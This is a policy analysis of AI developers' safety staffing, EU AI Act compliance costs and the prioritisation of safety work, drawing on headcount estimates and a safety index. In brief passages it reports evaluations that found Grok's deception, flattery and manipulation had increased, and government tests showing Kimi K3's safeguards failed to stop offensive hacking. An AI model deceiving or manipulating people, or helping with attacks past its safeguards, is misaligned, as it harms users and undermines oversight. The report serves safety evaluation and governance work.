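Musk disputes the interpretation. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that he called some of the departures part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". He also replied that everyone's job is safety (MEXC, *Everyone's job is safety*, 2026).

The evidence suggests that management was at least as much to blame for the image scandal as the size of the safety team. Siddiqui and colleagues found that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images, and xAI had deliberately loosened its rules on sexual content. The same managers might also have ignored warnings from five more evaluators. But the lack of staff probably did make it harder to raise concerns. X's safety staff had trouble working out which xAI team to contact, and one person clearly responsible for incidents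 could have solved that.

### The 3.4% figure

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated how many people work on safety at the leading laboratories and suggested that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson calls the count "a rough estimate".

*Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, reports second-hand that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together employ about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Mentat adds that the counting method is undisclosed, so the percentage is too uncertain to use as an established benchmark in a staffing plan.

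One part of the total, Mentat's estimate of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI, has some independent support. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, gave about the same number, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running report on the two men's legal fight. Kolter's description covered the teams for safeguards and evaluations, preparedness for severe risks, alignment, the written rules for model behaviour, and investigations.

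OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to Evans (2026), a newsletter citing the Financial Times, so its 200 safety staff made up about 4.4% of its workforce. If Olson's total includes those 200 people, the other three companies had about 173 safety staff among roughly 6,500 employees, or 2.7%. The share at xAI must have been far lower. The 3.4% figure is an average across companies that staff safety very differently, and it may not match any one company's share.

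### Why the counts are hard to compare

Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff range from 15 to about 200 because they count different roles. The highest covers everything from alignment research to investigations. The Washington Post's figure of "dozens" covers teams that do the same job as xAI's two or three people. The figure of 15 comes from a rough count of the AI safety field in 2025 and includes only technical safety researchers. The same count put OpenAI's governance staff at another 10.

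Mentat exaggerates the gap by comparing xAI's two or three safety staff with OpenAI's 200, because only the OpenAI figure includes people who worked on product safety and model behaviour. A fairer comparison is two or three at xAI against dozens at OpenAI, which still looks bad for xAI.

The count of the whole field came to about 600 FTEs in technical safety and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy, spread across companies, universities, non-profits and government bodies. It relied mostly on organisations' websites, and some entries were quite inaccurate. A member of one university centre listed with 10 technical staff said the real number was about 18. A researcher at another, listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant topics. These totals indicate how small the hiring pool is, but a developer can't use them to work out how many people to employ.

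Part-time safety work distorts headcounts more at small developers. The Future of Life Institute's rule counts each person only under their main team, so an engineer who spends two days a week on content filters is not counted as safety staff. This may make little difference at a large laboratory, which can afford specialists, but at a company of 40, people whose main job is something else may do most of the safety work.

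Some developers also get help from a parent company. At Alibaba, the team that builds the Qwen models shares safety work with the group's security team, according to the Future of Life Institute. Counting only the Qwen team would understate the safety staff, while counting the whole security team would include people who protect online shops. The same problem arises for developers inside other large groups and for a public institute that relies on its university's lawyers and IT security office.

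Contractors and outside testers rarely appear in a safety headcount either. xAI's human data team oversaw hundreds of "AI tutors", who labelled the chatbot's outputs to improve them. Some of that labelling could count as product safety work, but the tutors also trained the chatbot to take part in sexual conversations. Several outside organisations test OpenAI's models, and their staff are not on its payroll.

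An invented developer with 40 employees shows how much this can matter:

| Who does the safety work | FTE |
|---|---|
| One full-time safety engineer | 1.0 |
| Ten other engineers, each spending a tenth of their time on tests and filters | 1.0 |
| A lawyer, half-time | 0.5 |
| The parent university's security office | 0.5 |
| Outside red-teamers, six person-months a year | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 |

Under the Institute's rule, this developer would report one FTE, or 2.5% of its staff. Counting all the work gives 3.5 FTE, or almost 9%. Both answers are honest, so a developer comparing itself with a competitor should ask for a breakdown like this one. Otherwise, the two totals may measure different things.

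The broader count can also mislead, because part-time safety work is easy to overstate. Ten engineers who are each supposed to spend half a day a week on safety may spend none in the month before a launch. Time records or a list of the tests they finished would be better evidence than the plan. Musk's claim that safety is everyone's job is a more extreme case, because no one can check it and a regulator wouldn't know whom to call.

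### Should a developer use a fixed ratio?

An outsider needs only two numbers to check a fixed ratio. The ratio also makes neglect visible as a company grows. If a developer goes from 350 employees to 700 and still has 12 safety staff, its board should ask why. Some safety work grows with the business, especially handling abuse reports and customers' questions. China's rule on monitoring staff follows a similar logic.

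The table applies the three ratios above to developers of different sizes.

| Total staff | At 2.7% (the other three laboratories) | At 3.4% (all four) | At 4.4% (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 150 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 350 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 54 | 68 | 88 |

For the developer with 350 staff, the result is at least plausible. Twelve people could cover the main jobs, with some left over to act as deputies. The result is close to Z.ai's "10+" only by coincidence. Ten is 3.4% of about 294 people, but Z.ai probably employs more than that, and its figure counts only researchers and research engineers.

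For the developer with 40 staff, the ratio gives slightly more than one safety employee. Yet if both developers have a systemic-risk model, they have the same risks to assess and the same incident deadlines. That one employee would have to test the model, judge the results, write the report and be on call at night, with nobody to check the work. OpenAI's higher ratio still gives fewer than two people.

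The earlier hypothetical example of fixed and per-release work required 5 FTE for two major releases a year. At a ratio of 3.4%, a developer would need about 147 employees to have that many safety staff. The exact crossover depends on the invented workloads, but any developer with substantial fixed work will have one, and if it is smaller than that, following the ratio will leave it with too few safety staff.

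The ratio can also greatly overestimate how many safety staff a company needs. A translation company with 2,000 employees might have a team of six fine-tuning an open model for its own use. At 3.4%, the company would need 68 safety staff, more than ten for each person working on the model. Applying the ratio only to those six gives 0.2 of a person, which is probably too low even for a translation tool that handles confidential documents.

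Both problems arise because headcount is a poor guide to what a model can do or who can access it. Evans noted that OpenAI planned to grow to about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If its safety staff had stayed at 200, their share would have fallen from 4.4% to 2.5%. That drop might be worrying if the new employees were training and launching more models, but it would matter much less if they were selling existing ones.

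A more basic objection to 3.4% is that Olson published the count as a criticism, comparing the investment in safety roles to a rounding error. Nobody has shown that the four laboratories have enough safety staff, and the average includes xAI. A small developer that adopted 3.4% as its target would be copying a staffing level that Olson considers alarmingly low.

Frontier laboratories also spend part of their safety effort on forward-looking research, which a small developer may be able to read instead of repeating. This lowers the number of safety staff a small developer needs, while the fixed work raises it, and the ratio accounts for neither. The ratio is more useful for tracking one developer over time, provided the developer keeps counting in the same way. If it falls, that is a reason to check whether tests are late or incidents are unanswered.

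## Estimating what compliance costs in people and money

A developer can also work out its safety staffing by listing what the law requires and counting the months of work each task takes. Few people have published such a calculation for general-purpose models. The most detailed is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by an AI policy non-profit, written while the EU was still negotiating the Act. It concluded that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model, which it called negligible. That was probably right for the companies it covered. But the percentage is much larger for a small developer, and the final law requires different work from the draft used for the estimate.

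### The calculation, line by line

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the estimate has three items.

Internal evaluation costs €362,500, which pays for five extra full-time staff for three months. Three are operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year. The other two are red-teamers or research scientists on €424,906 a year, the highest salary The Future Society could find in a relevant job advertisement, which was for a job at Anthropic.

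External evaluation costs €101,162. An outside evaluator spends a month on the model and charges for ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day, or roughly €28,000, plus a flat €30,000 for everything else. The developer also lends the evaluator 1.5 of its own staff for the month, at a cost of about €34,000. The total is €92,000 per evaluation, but one model in ten is assumed to fail and need a second one, so the expected cost is 1.1 times as much.

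Documentation and quality management cost an estimated €360,000, made up of about €330,000 for a quality management system and €30,000 for technical documentation. Both amounts come from the Commission's 2021 figures for high-risk AI systems. A quality management system is a company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, with records to show that staff follow them. The estimate doesn't include the number of people needed for this work.

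The three items total €823,662. All other investment in the model comes to €60.7 million, so compliance makes up 1.34% of the combined sum.

For a model of 10^25 FLOP, internal evaluation takes four months instead of three, because the estimate adds a third to the duration for every tenfold increase in compute. The chance of failing the first external evaluation rises from 10% to 50%. Documentation and quality management cost the same as for the smaller model.

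| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 (15 person-months) | €483,333 (20 person-months) |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | €981,281 |
| All other investment | €60.7 million | €234.5 million |
| Compliance as a share of the whole | 1.34% | 0.42% |

When compute increases tenfold, the cost of compliance rises by only 19%, while the rest of the investment almost quadruples. On these assumptions, compliance is close to a fixed cost per model, so compliance as a percentage of investment depends mostly on the project's budget.

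### What the estimate gets wrong for a small developer

Some of the assumptions make the cost estimate too high. The salaries are from San Francisco, where, according to the memo, they are usually two to three times the European level. With European salaries, the total for the smaller model falls from €824,000 to between €560,000 and €620,000.

The estimate also charges the full cost of a quality management system to a single model, although a company can set up one system and use it for every later model. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), a note from the think tank that did the underlying costing for the Commission, puts the set-up cost at €193,000 to €330,000 and upkeep at €71,400 a year. The Future Society used the top of that range but left out the upkeep. A developer that releases one model a year and budgets from this estimate would therefore set aside too much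 in the first year and far too much in the second.

Other assumptions make the cost estimate too low. The five extra people are meant to join an existing red team. That was reasonable in 2023, because the memo counted only six companies with models above 10^24 FLOP, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. But a university consortium training its first large model may have no red team at all, and its new evaluators would spend some of their three months setting up the software that runs the tests.

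Ten days of outside expertise is also very little, at two and a half days for each of the four risks in the Code of Practice. The memo allows three months for a more stringent evaluation, but only at 10^26 FLOP. If a model of 10^25 FLOP needed the longer version, the expected cost of external evaluation would rise from €138,000 to about €324,000, and the total to about €1.17 million. The estimate also includes no money for computing power to run the tests, security for the weights, or staff to handle incidents after release.

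The figure for all other investment is the least suitable part for a small developer. Two-thirds of the €60.7 million is labour, which The Future Society calculated by halving OpenAI's staff costs for 2022, and it used the same €41.4 million for every size of model. Another €19.2 million is for chips and other hardware, on the assumption that the developer buys them outright for one model and counts their full price against that model. The memo justifies this on the grounds that cloud companies often couldn't supply big enough clusters at the time, so money for hardware was the real obstacle to building a model. That is a fair description of OpenAI in 2023 but a poor one of a public institute with time on a shared supercomputer, or a start-up that rents its chips by the hour.

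### How the size of the project changes the share

Renting chips makes a model of 10^24 FLOP much cheaper to train. A chip that does 10^15 useful operations per second would need 10^9 seconds, or about 278,000 hours. At an assumed rental price of €3 an hour, the training run costs about €830,000, almost exactly the estimated cost of the compliance work. Failed runs, data and a small team's salaries cost more than the final run, but the whole project could plausibly cost €5 million.

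The same €824,000 is then 14% of the total.

| All other project costs | Share taken by €824,000 of compliance |
|---|---|
| €1 million | 45% |
| €5 million | 14% |
| €20 million | 4.0% |
| €60.7 million | 1.34% |

European salaries would lower the share for the €5 million project to 10% or 11%, which is still a serious expense. A compliance cost given as a percentage therefore means very little without the size of the project. Two people who agree on every task and salary could still call the burden negligible or crushing, depending on whether they cite the bottom row or the top one.

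### What the enacted law would charge

Under the final Act, the €5 million project would not have to pay most of that €824,000. The Future Society based its estimate on Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 negotiating text because it was the most burdensome version under discussion. Article 28b would have applied to every foundation model (an older term that means much the same as "general-purpose model"), including small and openly licensed ones. It never became law, and the final Act kept evaluation duties only for models with systemic risk.

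| Item in the estimate | Legally required at 10^24 FLOP? | Legally required above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | No | Yes |
| External evaluation | No | Normally, for developers that follow the Code |
| Technical documentation | Yes, unless the open-licence exemption applies | Yes |
| Quality management system | No | Not by that name, but the Code's safety framework and risk governance take similar work |

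For the smaller model, only the documentation is left. At €30,000, it would be 0.6% of the total cost of the project.

The real figure is somewhat higher, because the estimate has no separate item for the copyright policy, the summary of training content, or the time spent answering the AI Office and companies that build on the model. If a lawyer and a data engineer each spent two months a year on these, at €10,000 a month, that would add €40,000 and bring the total to €70,000, or 1.4% of the project. The two months are a guess. The documentation should be quicker now than in 2023, because the Code comes with a model form, which Mondaq's *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication* links to. The open-licence exemption, where it applies, would remove the original €30,000.

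So the law requires less than a tenth of the work in the original estimate. But this is only the legal minimum, and a developer whose model can write working browser attacks has good reason to pay for evaluations even if the model used little compute.

Compliance costs are a problem mainly for developers that reach the stricter tier on a small budget. At the same rental price, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about €8.3 million, so a thrifty company might build such a model for €20 million before compliance. The estimated €981,000 for compliance would then be 4.7% of total spending, or almost 9% if the items missing from the estimate doubled that cost. The developer could avoid most of this cost by persuading the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced.

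A company that becomes a provider by heavily modifying someone else's systemic-risk model could be even worse off, because it doesn't have the original developer's budget.

### Nobody has priced the Code

There seems to be no public estimate of what it costs to follow the final Code of Practice. When the Commission published it in July 2025, it promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" compared with developers that show compliance in other ways, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The promise is plausible, but without a cost figure for either route, a developer can't tell how much it would save by signing.

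The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) says that the Commission's new simplification package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That estimate covers companies of every kind and several digital laws, so nobody can derive a figure for one model developer from it.

Developers' public statements don't help much either. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found few explicit references to the Act. Developers who mentioned it usually said who was responsible for compliance but seldom how they had achieved it. Some said the Act didn't apply because their model was not general-purpose. Many developers may be doing very little to comply, but others may keep their paperwork elsewhere, so the rarity of public references is weak evidence of how much work they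 do.

### Estimates in hours

American estimates tend to count hours, which are more useful than percentages for planning a team. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares official figures with answers from language models. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours their company would need.

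In one of the rules, the US Commerce Department had proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. The official estimate was 333 hours per company in the first year. ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. At 150 working hours a month, the estimates range from just under two person-months to more than seven.

Rinehart concluded that official figures are probably too low, but the evidence for this rule is thin. Two of the three models came within about 16% of the official figure, one below it and one above. Rinehart also had to calculate that figure from the department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry. The department said that between zero and 15 companies would have to report, and Rinehart divided by 15, which gives about 333 hours per company. Dividing by five would have given 1,000 hours, which is close to Claude's answer.

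The comparison is more persuasive for recurring work. For a Californian rule on privacy risk assessments, the state's economists expected 120 hours of work in the first year and assumed that each later year would take 15% to 30% of that, or 18 to 36 hours. The models' estimates for the first year varied, and ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours included the official figure. But all three models' estimates for later years were higher than the state's, at 40 to 240 hours a year. A developer that updates its model every few months should probably not budget for such a steep drop after the first year.

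Outsourcing also raises the cost. The economists priced the 120 hours at a blended wage of $56.40, or $6,768 in all. At the $148 an hour that Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants, the same work costs $17,760. Small developers are most likely to pay the higher rate, because they don't have enough of this work to employ someone for it.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the same method to New York's RAISE bill, whose duties are closer to those of the EU's stricter tier. The models estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year, or roughly 0.6 to 1.6 FTE at first and 0.2 to 0.9 FTE after that. These estimates are for the bill as it stood in June 2025, when it required regular outside audits and lawmakers had not yet brought it closer to California's law. Few non-frontier developers will have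 to do this work.

Nobody has checked the language models' estimates against the hours a real company spent, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. Rinehart calls them "heroic" and offers them as a gut check, which seems about right. Official estimates have a poor record too. In 2018, US government auditors found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

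Measured hours are much rarer. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) reports an AI Act audit of one company's chatbot that took 72 hours by hand. With automated checks, the audit took 18 hours and reproduced every finding. Automation saved most of the time spent collecting evidence, but people still had to judge the failures that the software flagged, which took 14 of the 18 hours. The audit found, among other problems, that nobody was overseeing the system as the law required. Fixing such problems could take far longer than the 72 hours spent finding them. The chatbot was also a finished product, and the legal duties for products differ from those for model providers.

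### The 17% figure

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost comes from a study that CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the Commission. The study estimated that compliance could raise the cost of a high-risk AI system, such as software that grades students, by up to 17% if the company was not already doing any of the required work. The estimate does not cover general-purpose models.

The Center for Data Innovation used this to forecast costs for the whole economy. Haataja and Bryson call the center a "high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* Mueller announced the forecast in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* and added that a smaller company using a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

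CEPS replied that its figures had been misused. The forecast seemed to apply the 17% to all spending on AI, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. At the 10% assumed in the study, the €31 billion falls to about €3 billion. Even that is too high, because most companies already test their products for accuracy and do some of the other required work. CEPS suspected that the Center had reached €400,000 by adding €330,000 for setting up a quality management system to €71,400 for a year's upkeep. A company that already has such a system would not pay the full set-up cost again.

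The numbers were still cited after the correction. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives both the 17% and the €400,000. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats the 17% without limiting it to high-risk systems, citing CEPS's own correction. A €31 billion cost appeared again in March 2026 in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece about makers of machinery and medical devices by Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of an industry group, though that figure may have a different origin.

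Even a correct figure for high-risk systems would not apply to a general-purpose model. The provider of a high-risk system has to arrange human oversight, check that the data suit the system's purpose and show that the product conforms to the law. Much of this depends on knowing what the system is for, which the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know. That developer also has other duties, such as the copyright policy, which the study could not have costed because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models.

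Assessment costs rise with the number of high-risk products, because a company has to assess each one, whereas a developer with one model keeps one set of model documentation however many products use it. Technical standards add to the costs for high-risk products. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that a company may need 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard, and that European standards bodies were considering about 35 of them.

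A developer that sells a recruitment tool built on its own model will have compliance costs for both the model and the tool. It should budget for them separately, because the model's paperwork won't replace the tool's own assessment.

### The complaint about overlapping laws

Developers who complain about the cost of regulation often mean how many laws overlap. In its policy paper *European AI*, Mistral AI lists seven such EU laws, including the AI Act, the data protection law GDPR and two cybersecurity laws. It argues that duplicate reporting places "a disproportionate burden on smaller actors", and asks for common templates, a single incident-reporting portal, and an exemption for companies that have already met an equivalent duty under another law.

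The paper gives no figure in euros or hours for this burden, and Mistral is lobbying for its own business. But a server breach illustrates the point about incidents. If an intruder copies the weights of a systemic-risk model and customers' personal data, the developer may have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours and send the AI Office a report under the Code within five days. Both cover the same facts but use different forms, and in a small company the people filling them in are probably also trying to get the intruder out.

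Interviews with other companies support the complaint. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop in the autumn of 2025. The software company SAP said that the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law could each require a report on what was probably the same incident. The bank N26 estimated an overlap of around 90% between the AI Act's conformity assessment and existing banking rules.

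An overlap of 90% makes the new law cheap to comply with only if regulators accept the documents the bank already has. If they want the same facts in another format, the bank has to do most of the work again. N26 said that it was duplicating documentation. Before hiring anyone to write new documents, a model developer could compare the Code's documentation form with the records it already keeps for data protection and security to see whether it can reuse them.

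Hacker and colleagues did not measure costs, so their study does not show that overlap costs more than the AI Act does on its own. Their interviewees also described the Act's documentation duties as "one of the most burdensome aspects". Many of the examples came from banks, carmakers and medical technology companies worried about high-risk systems, which face more sector rules that could conflict with the Act than a language model does. The German AI Association supported the study, but the interviewees included civil society groups, some of which suspected that "simplification" was a cover for weaker protection.

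For a small developer, the interviews are useful mainly because they describe costs that the estimates leave out. Tiplu, a German medical software company, said that tenders had begun to ask for products that meet all present and future legal requirements, and that customers' compliance officers were sending their own questions, which someone has to answer even if the law doesn't require it. A small legal technology company said that each development cycle now included an extra round of legal review, which takes staff time and delays the product. Tiplu's head of compliance had also been working for about a year and a half with a machine-learning developer who happened to be interested in regulation. A budget that counted only lawyers and evaluators would leave out that developer's time.

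## Deciding which safety work comes first

A small developer often can't afford every safety task and must choose which to leave out. The best public evidence on how developers choose is the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, in which seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. Companies ranked below the leaders are most likely to keep their work on everyday harms, and they often don't test for dangerous capabilities. For a developer that publishes its model weights, these priorities are nearly the reverse of what they should be.

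### What survives and what goes missing

The table shows grades for five companies that trail the leaders. "Current harms" covers how well a model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, along with privacy, labelling of AI-made content, past incidents and military use. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outsiders' role in them. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

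| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Risk assessment | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | F | F |

The pattern is clearest at Z.ai and Alibaba, which got C- on current harms and F on risk assessment. The gap was smaller at Anthropic, the top-ranked company, which got B- on current harms and C+ on risk assessment. No company got more than a D+ on existential safety.

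xAI is the exception. It got an F on current harms, with reviewers citing its image scandal, but its published capability tests earned it a D- on risk assessment, the best of the five.

These grades are only indirect evidence about short staffing. Of the five companies, only Z.ai and xAI have any public staffing figures for their safety teams, and Alibaba is a large company.

The index also reports benchmark scores, which show how good the safety work that developers keep can be. AIR-Bench sends a model 5,694 requests it should refuse, across 314 risk categories. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 94%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 93%, while Mistral Large 3 scored 40%. On HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaks, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max scored 99% and Mistral Large 3 scored 47%.

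A model can do well on these tests and still help with something far more dangerous. GLM-5.1 probably answered 98.4% of the index's expert virology questions, which experts think a model should refuse. The figure is labeled as if it were a refusal rate, but the index counts higher numbers as worse when it averages its results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5, so this weakness isn't confined to developers with small teams.

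### Z.ai's answers on emergencies and fine-tuning

Z.ai's answers to the index's survey fit the same pattern. The survey listed five parts of an emergency response, and Z.ai said it had all of them:

- It can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this in the past year.
- It can quickly tighten safeguards or switch off abilities such as web browsing, and has tested this too.
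- It has held at least one full live drill in the past year.
- It has a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock rota.
- It has 24-hour contacts at the relevant government agencies.

The index also prints the same answer under Alibaba, which must be a mistake because Alibaba did not return the survey. Nobody outside Z.ai has checked the answer, but it is believable because a company that sells an online service needs most of these things anyway. For example, an engineer who can undo a bad software update at night can probably also withdraw a bad model.

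Z.ai did less on fine-tuning tests for dangerous abilities. In such a test, the developer trains its model to do something harmful, such as designing a pathogen, to find out how much the model could help a determined criminal. Z.ai described its testing as "partial", which meant one or two high-risk areas, and ticked deception and autonomy but not biology, chemistry, hacking or persuasion.

That is an odd choice for a company that publishes its weights, because anyone can fine-tune a downloaded copy for hacking. OpenAI's approach makes more sense. It ran no fine-tuning tests on GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private, and instead tested a version without refusals. It did fine-tune gpt-oss, its open-weight family, for both biology and hacking.

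### What the model cards report

A model card is a developer's description of a new model and its test results. The index's researchers searched the cards and technical reports of each company's flagship model for five kinds of dangerous-capability test. The table compares three of them.

| Kind of test | xAI's Grok 4.1 | Z.ai's GLM-5 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | General knowledge, faulty lab protocols, scientific papers, gene cloning, dual-use chemistry | No details | None reported |
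| Hacking | A knowledge quiz and a set of hacking puzzles | One score, presented as a measure of ability | None reported |
| Automating AI research | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Deception and loss of control | Lying under pressure; flattery | None reported | None reported |
| Manipulation | Covered by the deception tests | None reported | None reported |

All five rows were empty for DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai said in its survey response that it had commissioned no outside tests before release, and the researchers found no public mention of such tests for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

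The GLM-5 hacking score is the most revealing entry because Z.ai had already done the technical part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. It ran CyberGym, a benchmark that tests how well a model finds vulnerabilities in real open-source software, and reported 43.2%. But it presented the score as an achievement, without asking what a criminal could do with a model that capable or whether the score should affect the release. Answering those questions would take judgement and a few days of writing, but hardly any computing power.

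xAI had the opposite problem. It ran a respectable set of tests, including some on a version of Grok without safeguards, and found that deception and manipulation had increased. Yet the card assigned no level of risk, and reviewers found no procedure that linked bad results to a decision about release.

These cards are no longer the latest. Z.ai and Mistral both set aside time for security testing before publishing the weights of their next flagship models, so either might now get a better grade.

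### Does the index measure safety or disclosure?

One objection to the index is that it rewards companies for disclosing their practices. The index notes that its reliance on public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Z.ai's emergency plan counts because the company answered the survey, but Mistral would get no credit for even an excellent plan if it neither published the plan nor answered the survey.

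This objection is strong for risk assessment, where an F could mean that the company ran no tests or that it ran some and kept the results private. It is much weaker for the benchmark part of current harms, because those scores come from running the models. Mistral Large 3 had the worst average on all four sets of safety benchmarks in the index, and disclosing more would not have changed its scores.

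Mistral instead complained to Axios that the index penalises open models, even though the businesses that use them can add the controls they need. That is reasonable when the user is a bank with its own security team, but a fraudster who downloads the model won't add any controls. Axios also points out that several of the reviewers are well known for speaking about the dangers of advanced AI. They may grade existential safety more harshly than other experts would, but their views can't explain why a row in a model card is empty.

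The grades are therefore a fair guide to what these companies can show, but a regulator or customer who wants to know what they do in practice should ask for dated test results.

### Why the dangerous-capability tests go missing

Lack of money is only a partial explanation. Alibaba can afford any test on the list, and xAI, which is also rich, got a lower overall grade than Z.ai. xAI published its Grok 4.1 results in November 2025. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of that year. If a team that small could run published tests in biology, hacking and honesty, a company worth billions could too.

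Computing power may be a tighter limit than cash. Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", and a long test uses chips that could be training the next model. A shortage of chips could justify not running thousands of simulated network attacks, but it would hardly justify skipping a question-and-answer test of biology knowledge, which needs little compute.

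A shortage of specialists could plausibly explain the gaps in biology tests, where someone has to judge whether an answer would really help to make a weapon. It is a poor explanation for the gaps in hacking tests, since these companies employ excellent programmers and Z.ai had already run the benchmark.

Customer demand better explains which safety work comes first. Buyers notice when a chatbot insults them or goes offline, and they compare coding scores, but they rarely ask whether a model could help someone grow a virus. Demand also varies by customer. Mistral's business customers may prefer a model that rarely refuses requests, which would help explain the company's low scores on current harms.

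The Chinese companies' grades are largely consistent with what Chinese regulation requires. China's binding rules cover refusals, privacy and AI labels, with penalties of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. No binding national rule requires testing models for biological or hacking ability, although a draft standard in Shanghai mentions both. The index credits all three Chinese companies with labelling AI-written text, but its evidence is the law itself, not a check of their output. It found no such labelling at xAI or Mistral. The reviewers thought the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation. But DeepSeek works under the same rules and got a D- on current harms, so regulation can't fully explain the grades.

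Leaders' beliefs probably matter too. The reviewers called Mistral the most dismissive of severe risks, and its card reported no tests for them. Meta began to engage with those risks after a change of leadership, ran more internal and outside evaluations, and rose from sixth place to fourth. Meta was rich before and after, so money can't explain the change, though new laws might. But a worried leader isn't enough. Musk supported a California AI safety bill, and xAI still got an F on existential safety.

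Regulation and customers seem to explain most of the safety work that survives, and leaders' priorities seem to explain more of the missing work than a lack of money does. This is a tentative judgement based on five companies. The table lists evidence that would help to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Lack of money | The developer adds the missing tests soon after a large funding round, with no new law or change of leaders |
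| Lack of specialists | It tests for hacking but not biology, its biology posts stay vacant, and it accepts outside experts when someone offers them |
| Customer demand | Tender documents ask about refusals and uptime but not dangerous capabilities, and tests appear when a large customer asks |
| Regulation | Safeguards are stronger in the languages and countries that regulators check, and tests appear just before a legal deadline |
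| Leaders' doubts | Staff proposed the tests, the budget could cover them, and managers said no |

By the time Mistral red-teamed Mistral Large 4, it had raised more money, built a much more capable model and come under a regulator with the power to fine it. Any of these could have been the reason for the red-teaming, and finding out which one was requires inside information.

### An order of priority

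A short-staffed developer should start with the safety work the law requires, then address decisions it cannot reverse after release. After that, it should do work that takes little effort relative to the risk it removes, and leave research that other people can do until last.

Legal duties come first because they are mandatory, and failing to meet one can get the model taken off the market. They also take an EU provider below the systemic-risk tier only a few person-months a year. In the systemic-risk tier, they include dangerous-capability evaluations, so they largely overlap with the next priority.

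Paperwork can take up all the time available for safety work. A developer can limit this by assigning the documents to a lawyer and a data engineer outside the safety team. The developer also controls the release date, so if the documents are ready but the hacking tests are not, it should postpone the release.

Safety work on irreversible steps, such as releasing a model for download, comes next because mistakes in them keep causing harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hole in a model's safeguards causes €50,000 of harm a week. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the hole within two weeks, the total is €100,000. If people use downloaded copies for two years, it is €5.2 million. The gap would be smaller if people used the old model less as better ones appeared, but it would still be large. The Decoder reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that open models with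 growing hacking ability create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how a test can come too late. According to the news site Forkast, British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment on 23 July 2026, which found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from carrying out offensive hacking. Moonshot released the weights four days later. That is probably enough time to cancel a release, but not to retrain a model of that size.

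After that, the developer should compare tasks by the harm they prevent per month of work. Suppose a team has two person-months left, and these are its options:

| Task | Person-months | Expected harm prevented | Per person-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise withdrawing the model | 0.5 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Block publicly known jailbreaks | 1 | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Build a new content filter | 2 | €200,000 | €100,000 |

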